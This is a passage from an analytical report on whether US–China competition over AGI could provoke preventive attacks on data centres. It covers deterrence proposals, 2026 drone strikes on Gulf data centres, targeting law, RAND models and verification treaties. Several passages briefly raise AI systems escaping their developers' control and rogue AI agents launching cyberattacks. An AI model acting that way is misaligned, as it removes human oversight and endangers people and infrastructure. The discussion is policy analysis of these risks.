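The proposal assumes that leaders would expect superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power. Fearon, whose model of preventive war describes how such an expectation could lead to an attack, doubts that AGI would give its owner that kind of power over nuclear states. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that these states could still hide and move their weapons, use decoys, and cut their launch systems off from outside networks. An attacker could never rehearse a disarming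 strike under real conditions, and even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, neither Washington nor Beijing needs to take extreme measures to stop the other from developing AGI first.

*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that no government can stake its survival on the forecasts being wrong. Mueller's answer, that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI even if those beliefs are mistaken, is more useful for predicting behaviour. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces.

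Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, using the case in which the United States leads and China feels threatened.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM works as predicted. The first two steps together have a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6), which leaves about a 17 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the steps as more independent than they probably are, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States not to back down. Still,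 someone who accepts them can think MAIM has a fair chance of working and also expect a considerable risk of a dangerous confrontation.

### Stokes's case for planning strikes on China

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former member of President Obama's national security staff, brought the idea of attacking data centres closer to American policy debate. His CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI*, considers what the United States and China might do if AGI were imminent or already existed. Its nine recommendations include that the US government run an exercise on "when and how" it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first.

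Stokes wants Washington to study options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force. He wrote that if China were about to reach AGI first, the government should consider strikes on the data centres involved, including preventive strikes before the system was finished. At an online event in early September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war. He was asking officials to plan, and he also recommended talks with China about AI.

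William Hartung, an arms analyst at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, said that bombing Chinese data centres over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

MAIM is directed at any state that makes a unilateral bid for dominance, including the United States. Stokes's proposal was meant to stop China from achieving dominance first, and an American lead would not trigger the same response. Beijing would probably notice this difference, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the purpose was to preserve American superiority.

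The threshold is also much less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja say that threatening sabotage over "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" would not give a rival a useful idea of what to avoid. The CNAS report itself warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment, and that having it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Both points weaken the case for a preventive strike, because the United States would risk nuclear war at a moment it might misjudge, over an advantage that might not materialise.

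Stokes argues that stealing from China would be legally and morally acceptable because it reciprocates China's alleged record of stealing American technology. That reasoning does not extend to air strikes, since China has never bombed an American data centre.

### The missing Chinese side of the debate

Public Chinese responses to MAIM are scarce. The critics Hendrycks and Khoja answer by name come from the American policy debate, and most of the discussion is about what China would do but quotes no one in China.

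This may be partly because Chinese leaders are less interested in superintelligence. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. CNAS, however, reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it matters less to Chinese developers than to those in Silicon Valley. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest rather than a sudden, decisive defeat.

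Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones to AI's strategic importance. They may be, but an analyst can think AI is strategically important without expecting one company's model to decide the balance of power. A Chinese leader who did not expect this would have little reason to threaten American projects. If the United States threatened Chinese projects, that leader might see the talk of superintelligence as an excuse for attacking a commercial rival.

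## What could make an attack on AI infrastructure escalate

Iran bombed an American company's data centres five months before Stokes urged Washington to plan for strikes on Chinese data centres. These attacks are the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens when a state targets AI infrastructure. But they happened during a war that started for other reasons, so predictions about a peacetime attack on an AI project still depend mostly on theory, games and surveys.

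### The strikes in the Gulf and Tehran

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes a devastating fire, power cuts and further damage during the firefighting. People in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps that ran on Amazon's computers, and Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other regions. The centres were still not working normally on 11 March.

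A third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, but it is unclear whether Iran was targeting it. Just Security cites reports that a drone landed nearby, and says Iran may have narrowly missed the centre or been attacking something else. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers count it among Iran's attacks on data centres.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence activities, but did not explain how an attack would do that. Iran also called the centres legitimate military targets and later threatened American companies by name.

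According to Moffet and Travers, American and Israeli forces responded on 5 March by bombing at least two of Tehran's 15 data centres. If this was retaliation in kind, it took only four days. But those forces had been bombing Tehran since 28 February and might have hit the data centres anyway.

Nobody has published evidence that any army was using the Amazon sites. The US military buys cloud computing from Amazon under a contract awarded in 2023, but it normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on military premises. According to Just Security, any military use of the Gulf centres was more likely to be running AI software than storing data, because computing close to the fighting reduces delays.

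Iran's drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf were wartime retaliation. Iran objected to the sites' help with military operations already under way, and destroying a few buildings could hardly have slowed AI development in the United States. The strikes therefore cannot show whether bombing a data centre would start a war, but they are evidence that drones can disable commercial computing sites and that the harm quickly reaches people outside the conflict.

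### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight and applies equally to an aggressor and its victim. It is separate from the UN Charter's rules on whether a state may use force at all. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. A data centre is a military objective if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring a "definite military advantage".

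A building that stores military intelligence or runs targeting software would normally meet this test. A contract between its owner and the armed forces would not be enough, because the building itself has to be doing military work. A building can also qualify through its intended future use, but not through a mere possibility of military use. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

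Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a military objective, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count that damage, and must call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. That gain may be small if the armed forces have copies of their data elsewhere.

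On either view, the attacker has to consider foreseeable harm outside the building, such as injuries to patients if a hospital loses its computer systems. Trouble using a banking app does not count unless it leads to physical harm. Because outsiders seldom know which services a data centre supports, an attacker may have little idea how much harm to expect.

Just Security reaches no firm conclusion about the Gulf strikes, because too little is known about how the centres were used. Moffet and Travers say the strikes were likely war crimes. They found no public information to support Iran's claim of military use, and they argue that a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. They say there is too little information to judge the strikes in Tehran, but add that such attacks risk being indiscriminate.

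Governments also have a duty to protect their own civilians by separating military from civilian computing where they can. South Korea has a separate military data centre, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. But separation makes the military site easier for an enemy to identify, so it could reduce the harm from an attack while making one more likely.

A preventive strike on an AI project would be harder to justify than a wartime strike on a data centre that runs military software. In peacetime the attacker would have to explain why it could use force at all, and then show that an unfinished model was meant for military use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which American officials might cite, does not prove that a particular building is doing military work. Third parties would therefore have good legal grounds for calling the strike aggression.

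### When a preventive attack might seem worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash, whose 2025 working paper rated the risk of preventive war over AGI as low, developed a framework for judging it at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes from the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables:

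- The expected shift in power. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. If AI systems rapidly improve themselves and the first state to build AGI keeps its lead, the others may expect to be weak permanently.
- How well an attack would work. Bombing is more promising if AGI depends on a few enormous data centres. It is less promising if the work is spread over many sites, or if the rival can rebuild with the knowledge it already has.
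- How much an attack would cost. The cost includes retaliation, which between nuclear powers could mean nuclear war.
- Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The feared conflict might be a war, or a series of extreme demands once the rival is strong. A state has less reason to attack a friendly country's AI project, just as Israel bombed Iraq's reactor but has had no reason to fear France's nuclear weapons.

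Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader counts domination by a rival as a loss of 80, a general war as a loss of 100, and a strike itself as a loss of 1. Let b be the leader's confidence that the rival will dominate without a strike, q the chance that a strike prevents this, and r the chance that a strike causes a general war. Striking looks worthwhile to the leader if b × q × 80 is greater than 1 + r × 100.

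| | Chance the strike works (q) | Chance of general war (r) | Confidence needed to strike (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 20% | More than about 53% |
| Leader thinks the fighting can be contained | 50% | 5% | More than 15% |
| Target's projects are more resilient | 25% | 20% | Over 100%, so never worthwhile |

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a national superintelligence project could provoke an attack. A rival might think it could keep an attack limited, especially if it used hackers or conventional weapons. That belief makes an attack more tempting, but it could be wrong.

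The third row shows why RAND advises building data centres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy has the same aim, and they say it draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. MAIM calls for nearly the opposite, because it depends on AI projects remaining exposed. In this example, an exposed project is at risk of a strike whenever the leader is frightened enough and thinks the strike will work.

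Burdette and Demelash's low estimate makes sense because a leader would have to believe all at once that AGI would be decisive and irreversible, that force could stop it without a general war, and that the rival was bent on the leader's destruction. If any of these beliefs is missing, waiting or negotiating becomes more attractive.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The paper also says it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". This is only partly reassuring, because the paper notes that the same complacency could lead states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. That complacency may also be fading, since Stokes's report shows that a former White House official already takes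 preventive strikes seriously.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney is more pessimistic. He uses Fearon's theory to argue that the risk of war would be significant shortly before one state develops superintelligence, because each side would have reasons to lie about its strength and the leading state would face a commitment problem. Delaney describes a world where superintelligence is close and governments know it, which is also the case Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely leaders are to believe they are in that world.

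Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, perhaps because a state that already had AGI would know its value, while a state trying to stop a rival would be acting on a forecast. The monopolist might also have better weapons and less fear of retaliation. On this view, the leader may be the more likely attacker, whereas MAIM's supporters mostly worry about a frightened state attacking the leader.

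The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to stay that way, which is some reason to doubt that a state would attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI. An AGI monopoly might be more tempting to defend if it seemed to offer protection from retaliation, but Fearon is most sceptical that it would.

### Nuclear weapons, beliefs and speed

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed intense conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins. That may be the weaker side if it cares more about the issue.

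Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise argues that military AGI would not protect its owner from an enemy's nuclear weapons.

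If leaders accepted this, they would have much less reason to attack a rival's AI project. But the comparison with an auction also suggests how an attack could escalate. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would be willing to run large risks over a data centre, whatever the building's commercial value. An attacker that saw the project as a commercial venture could badly underestimate the response.

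Fearon allows that AI could cause trouble short of conquest. If AI made a disarming nuclear strike somewhat more likely to succeed, the threatened state would probably build more weapons or change how it controlled them, and either could be dangerous. In a severe crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike first. He sees one possible benefit in AI-assisted hacking, which could leave both sides unsure whether their own weapons would work and so less willing to start a war.

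Mueller expects leaders to act on their beliefs about AGI even if Fearon is right about its limits. He still doubts that AI would often lead to war, because AI would have to give a state a new motive to attack and deterrence would then have to fail. Interstate wars are rare even though hostile governments are common, and Mueller sees little reason for deterrence to work less well against attacks over AI unless leaders come to think AI has made the world far more dangerous. China's leaders might also be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

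Small attacks worry him more than large ones. A massive strike on American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, but the attacker could expect no such response below some level of damage, which neither side can know in advance. Sabotage may also be cheap, and a state has little reason to forgo a cheap attack even if the chance of success is tiny. The danger is that the victim will identify the attacker or respond more harshly than expected.

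Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the attacker, which can conflict. MAIM calls for building data centres far from cities to limit deaths. But Mueller notes that placing valuable assets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable, because an attack on them would cause more outrage. Building data centres near cities would therefore make an attack less likely but its consequences worse.

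Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how capable their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period if governments could observe it.

Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, thinks the speed of the AI race is itself dangerous. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ways to communicate and ideas such as mutual assured destruction, while positions in the AI race can change within weeks or months. A state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other too quickly for humans to intervene,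 much as trading software did in the May 2010 stock market crash.

The two arguments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because both describe leaders making decisions without enough reliable information. Both imply that a fast, secret race would be dangerous. Kreps assumes moderate openness, such as published test results and visible computing sites. The volume's editors ask whether states under competitive pressure would allow even that. Iran stopped most inspections after the bombing in 2025, which suggests that fear makes states more secretive.

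### Games, models and surveys

RAND has held a series of exercises called "The Day After AGI", in which participants advise the US government during a fictional crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures.

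This supports Burdette and Demelash's claim that beliefs about AGI affect the willingness to act aggressively. It also suggests a practical danger, because the participants who most wanted drastic action made plans that left the least room for other officials to check the evidence. But the exercise only shows how people argue when given a scenario, so it can't be used to estimate how often governments would reach the same point.

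In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players played the president's most senior security advisers responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Attribution could be harder in such a case than after Stuxnet, because a government might be unable to tell whether a rival had ordered the attack or lost control of its AI. Retaliating against a state that was itself a victim would start a conflict neither side had chosen.

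RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a mathematical model with no human players. It starts by placing the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the model predicts that each country will sabotage the other.

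The model predicted a worse outcome when it included powerful new weapons, repeated rounds of play or the option of striking first. Repeated play often helps people cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating, but it may help less if one round could leave a player too weak to punish anyone. These results depend on the payoffs RAND assumed, and Washington and Beijing may not value growth, safety and dominance in those proportions.

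Surveys on the subject are even weaker evidence. In one online experiment on conflict over AI, 38 percent of the 100 participants authorised a strike, with a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points from chance alone. A larger sample would reduce that error, but the participants would still not face the decision as a president or general would, with intelligence agencies to consult and cities at risk. The result suggests that ordinary people do not find the idea unthinkable, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a government would attack.

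The cyber-retaliation experiments described earlier are better evidence of what makes people angry, because they had larger samples and compared different versions of an attack. But they did not cover AI projects, and nobody knows whether the public would see a ruined data centre as harm to the country or as a company's loss.

### What would raise the risk

The factors below begin with those that have some support from real conflicts and end with those that depend mainly on argument.

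- A threat to the government's survival. Iran retaliated far more widely after the killing of its supreme leader in 2026 than after the bombing of its nuclear plants in June 2025. An attack on AI would be more dangerous if the target thought AI was essential to its survival, or if the attacker also killed political leaders.
- Earlier restraint that brought no reward. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again within nine months of its mild response. A state that had tolerated one attack on its data centres might decide that tolerating a second would invite a third.
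- A war already under way. Iran hit Amazon's data centres within a day of being attacked. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it, even if AI had nothing to do with the cause of the war.
- Deaths and lost services. In survey experiments, lethal cyberattacks produced much more support for retaliation than harmless ones. The Gulf strikes showed that damage to a shared data centre spreads to its customers, so an attacker that expected to harm one company could also harm hospitals.
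- A clearly identified attacker. Denials reduced support for escalation in the experiment about sunken oil tankers, and Syria did not respond to a raid that Israel refused to claim. A state could deny sabotaging software, but a large missile strike would be impossible to disguise.
- Confidence that an attack will be easy or can be contained. Such confidence made players more aggressive in the war game about hacking nuclear controls. Governments might behave the same way towards data centres, though no real case tests this.
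- Too little time or information. Participants in RAND's exercise gave different advice depending on how long they thought they had. Iran's missing uranium also shows how an attack can leave the attacker knowing less about the programme it fears.
- Belief that a rival's lead would be permanent. The RAND framework and Delaney's argument both treat this as a main reason to attack. No state is known to have used force because of such a belief about AI, so its importance remains a prediction.

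## Whether limits on AI can be made acceptable to a rival

A state that keeps frontier AI from a rival while developing it will probably look hostile to that rival, even if it only wants safety. It would look less hostile if it accepted the same limit and let the rival verify its compliance. The United States and China talked about the risks of AI for much of 2026, but by early December neither had agreed to limit how powerful its own systems could become.

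### What a target can learn from a limit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target thinks the denier is equally likely to want safety or dominance. A denier seeking safety would impose one-sided denial with probability 0.6, and one seeking dominance would do so with probability 0.9. After seeing one-sided denial, the target lowers its probability that the denier wants safety from 0.50 to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40.

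| What the target sees | Probability if the denier wants safety | Probability if it wants dominance | Target's belief in safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided denial | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| A limit that also binds the denier | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| The same limit, if a dominance-seeker would often accept it and break it later | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The target learns little from one-sided denial, because a state would often choose it whether or not it sought dominance. A shared limit is much more informative if a state seeking dominance would hardly ever accept one. But if such a state could easily sign and cheat, the target learns almost nothing from the signature. Inspection helps by making cheating harder, which keeps the probability that a dominance-seeking state would accept the limit near 0.05.

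The effect of a limit also depends on the target's history with the denier. If a target began with a 0.20 belief in the denier's good intentions, that belief would rise to 0.60 after a limit that was hard to fake, but only to 0.23 after one that was easy to fake. Iran probably starts near 0.20, because it has been bombed twice during negotiations.

Even modest reassurance can be enough to prevent a war. In the starting case of the example based on Burdette and Demelash's framework, a leader would strike only if they thought the chance of the rival dominating was above about 53 percent. If the target assumes that a state seeking dominance will achieve it, one-sided denial raises its estimate of that chance to 60 percent, while the limit that is easy to fake leaves it at 45 percent, below the threshold for a strike.

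### Keeping a lead and promising not to abuse it

Under a shared limit, the leading state would give up much of its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could keep its lead and still convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI would give any state a decisive strategic advantage, but they worry that a foreign government might expect one and start a preventive war.

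They describe two obstacles to a believable promise. The power shift problem is that penalties that restrain a state today may have little effect once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and an official who was moderate when dominance was impossible may become less moderate once it is within reach.

States usually try to prove their intentions through costly signals, which are actions that a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking. Patell and Guest sort these signals by when the state incurs the loss and whether its later behaviour changes the size of that loss.

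| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow rules |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets deposited with a third country |

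Their formal model shows why spending money is not enough to reassure a rival. In an example with invented numbers, an aggressive leader would gain 10 by dominating its rival, and any leader would lose 3 if the rival attacked early. A reassuring gesture costs 2. A restrained leader would pay this to avoid an attack, but so would an aggressive one, because it could dominate the rival later and still come out 8 ahead. The rival therefore can't tell from the gesture which kind of leader it faces.

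A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is large. If the penalty is 2, the aggressive leader breaks the promise and still gains 8. If it is more than 10, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping the promise. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader it is facing.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that had achieved dominance might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that reputation alone would make the promise credible.

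They also answer the American objection that reassuring a rival is an undeserved concession. Reassurance, they say, is meant to spare the United States a war, and American planners sometimes shaped their nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable instead of trying to win. The argument holds only if leaders value avoiding a war more than keeping the option to trample the rival.

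### Promises that are hard to break

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a stronger kind of promise, one that the country making it cannot later break. For example, the United States might build AI that could not design overwhelming weapons, or that would refuse to even if its operators asked. A rival that was sure of this would not have to fear that a new president would break the promise.

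No one can yet guarantee to a rival that American AI will not be used against it. Developers cannot make their models reliably refuse harmful requests. The rival would also have to confirm that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. This might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a harmless model might help to invent something that others could turn into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same restrictions.

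Patell and Guest suggest several ideas that would need new technology or a great change in politics:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or that shut down when they enter a rival's airspace.
- It could arrange for important assets, such as military data centres, to lose power automatically if it struck first. They compare this to the automatic return of UN sanctions under the 2015 Iran deal.

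They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these today. They also propose milder measures, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of caution, and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. Some of these measures could backfire. For instance, a rival might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the United States would soon have such weapons.

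A later government could also reverse most of the milder measures, as the United States showed when it left the Iran deal. American officials would be making these promises while the government's AI Action Plan called for unchallenged technological dominance. Patell and Guest's best answer is that China's leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. If so, several weak measures together might keep them from attacking. And the measures would only have to last until China caught up or found some other protection.

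The United States could combine chip controls with restraint, which addresses a rival's fear of what the leading country will do with its lead. Restraint would not resolve China's complaint that the controls deprive it of economic development, because China would lose that development even if the United States never threatened it.

### Pledges not to attack

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others.

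He does not expect these promises to settle much on their own, because the two governments trust each other too little. His plan relies mainly on resilience. Each country would spread out and protect its AI infrastructure, and prepare its power grids, hospitals and other services to survive AI-enabled attacks. The United States would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling behind, and improve its intelligence on Chinese progress.

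Frelinger and Mueller emphasize resilience even more in their "Rideout" strategy. The United States would try to avoid disaster and keep its options open however the race to AGI went. It would also develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They say explicitly that the strategy is not a plan to win the race or slow it down.

These strategies largely avoid the charge of aggression because they do not deny the rival anything. The pledge resembles the India–Pakistan agreement, under which each side keeps the nuclear programme the other fears. Resilience requires no trust, and a state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres.

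They are less useful to someone who thinks superintelligence itself is the danger. If an AI system could escape its developers' control, a promise not to attack the project would protect the source of the danger. And if Mazarr is wrong to expect gradual progress, his preparations might come too late.

Mazarr's pledge is also limited to attacks, and he does not say whether it would affect export controls. The United States could keep every promise in his plan, which would give Beijing one less reason to fear a strike, and still restrict China's access to chips.

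### A cap for every country

A treaty could instead deny the most powerful AI to everybody. RAND's game-theory model suggests that the United States and China might want one if they face growing shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control. Simpler versions of the model predict that the two countries will sabotage each other, but when these dangers are included, they could cooperate to stop the spread of dangerous AI.

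MIRI's technical governance team has published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team believes that developers are not close to being able to control superintelligence and that building it too early could lead to human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades.

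The main limit applies to the total number of calculations that developers use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition approves and monitors the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The proposed cap is about a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁴ calculations used to train DeepSeek's R1. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Better methods would let developers do more with the same number of calculations, so the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

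The coalition would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations.

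Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking. The United States and China could each use their own methods to verify compliance and would not have to rely on an international body. They would also be the first two members of the council that ran the agreement.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such checks would become much harder if developers learned to train good models with less computing power or across many scattered sites. It recommends combining several imperfect methods and argues that good verification could make governments more willing to sign an agreement. That is plausible, because a government that could catch cheating early would risk less by joining.

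Research would be harder to check than chips. A new training method can fit in a short document, so inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also learn a good deal about each country's most valuable companies. After the American spying in Iraq, China would have reason to worry about where that information went, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

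Scher and colleagues also say openly that the treaty would give up the American lead. An American signature would be persuasive because of that loss. China has less computing power and somewhat weaker models, so it would give up less under a common cap, and its acceptance would be weaker evidence of its motives. The loss also makes it hard to win support for the treaty in Washington, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

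### A state that refuses to join

The cap would fail if one capable country did not join. According to Scher and colleagues, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries did. They expect nearly every state to join if the United States and China lead, partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure.

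A state that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. The enforcement outline ends with "disrupt ASI development if needed", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Disruption could range from hacking to bombing, and any of it would be preventive action against a state that had not attacked anyone.

A state that had not joined the treaty would have a strong legal complaint if the coalition bombed one of its data centres. A treaty normally creates no duties for non-members, and an agreement among members cannot override the UN Charter's ban on force. The coalition would therefore need the Security Council's authority for the strike. With the United States and China on the same side, the Council might agree, though Russia, Britain or France could still use a veto. Enforcement against a member that cheated would be easier to defend,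 because it would have broken a promise.

Third parties would still have better reasons to tolerate enforcement than they had in 1981 or 2025. The enforcers would be giving up the same capability, so it would be harder to accuse them of wanting it for themselves. The enforcers could also argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country. If most governments had signed the agreement, many of the states judging the attack would have endorsed the rule it enforced.

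The target would probably still call it aggression. Iraq described its disarmament as an assault on its sovereignty, even though the disarmament had Security Council authority and widespread support. A state that refused the limits could also point out that the United States and China would keep stronger models than any newcomer could legally train and would run the council that decided the rules. Jaswant Singh attacked a similar privilege when he defended India's nuclear tests. Giving other regions a permanent seat on the council, or guaranteeing access to the existing models, would weaken this complaint.

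The risk of escalation would depend less on the treaty than on which country refused. Sanctions might be enough against a small country that imports all its chips. If Russia refused, the coalition would have to consider attacking a nuclear power to prevent AI development that its inspectors could not examine. It would face the same uncertainty about the target's progress as under MAIM, but with more partners and an agreed rule.

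### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Chinese state media were more suspicious when news of formal talks emerged in July. According to Asia Times (2026), they said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on China anyway.

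Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, while he was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

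The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and referred to "AI incidents". The difference is small, but the American term could cause needless alarm in an urgent message.

If an AI system escaped control and attacked foreign networks, the government responsible could use the channel to say quickly that it had not ordered the attack. Players in RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents lacked this kind of information. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A government might also use it to lie about an attack it had ordered.

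The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought.

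In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also welcomed the new limits on remote access. A Chinese official would have heard a promise that required little of the United States, alongside a policy that was already reducing China's access to computing power. The policy is better evidence of American priorities than the promise, and it confirmed what Chinese state media had predicted in the summer.

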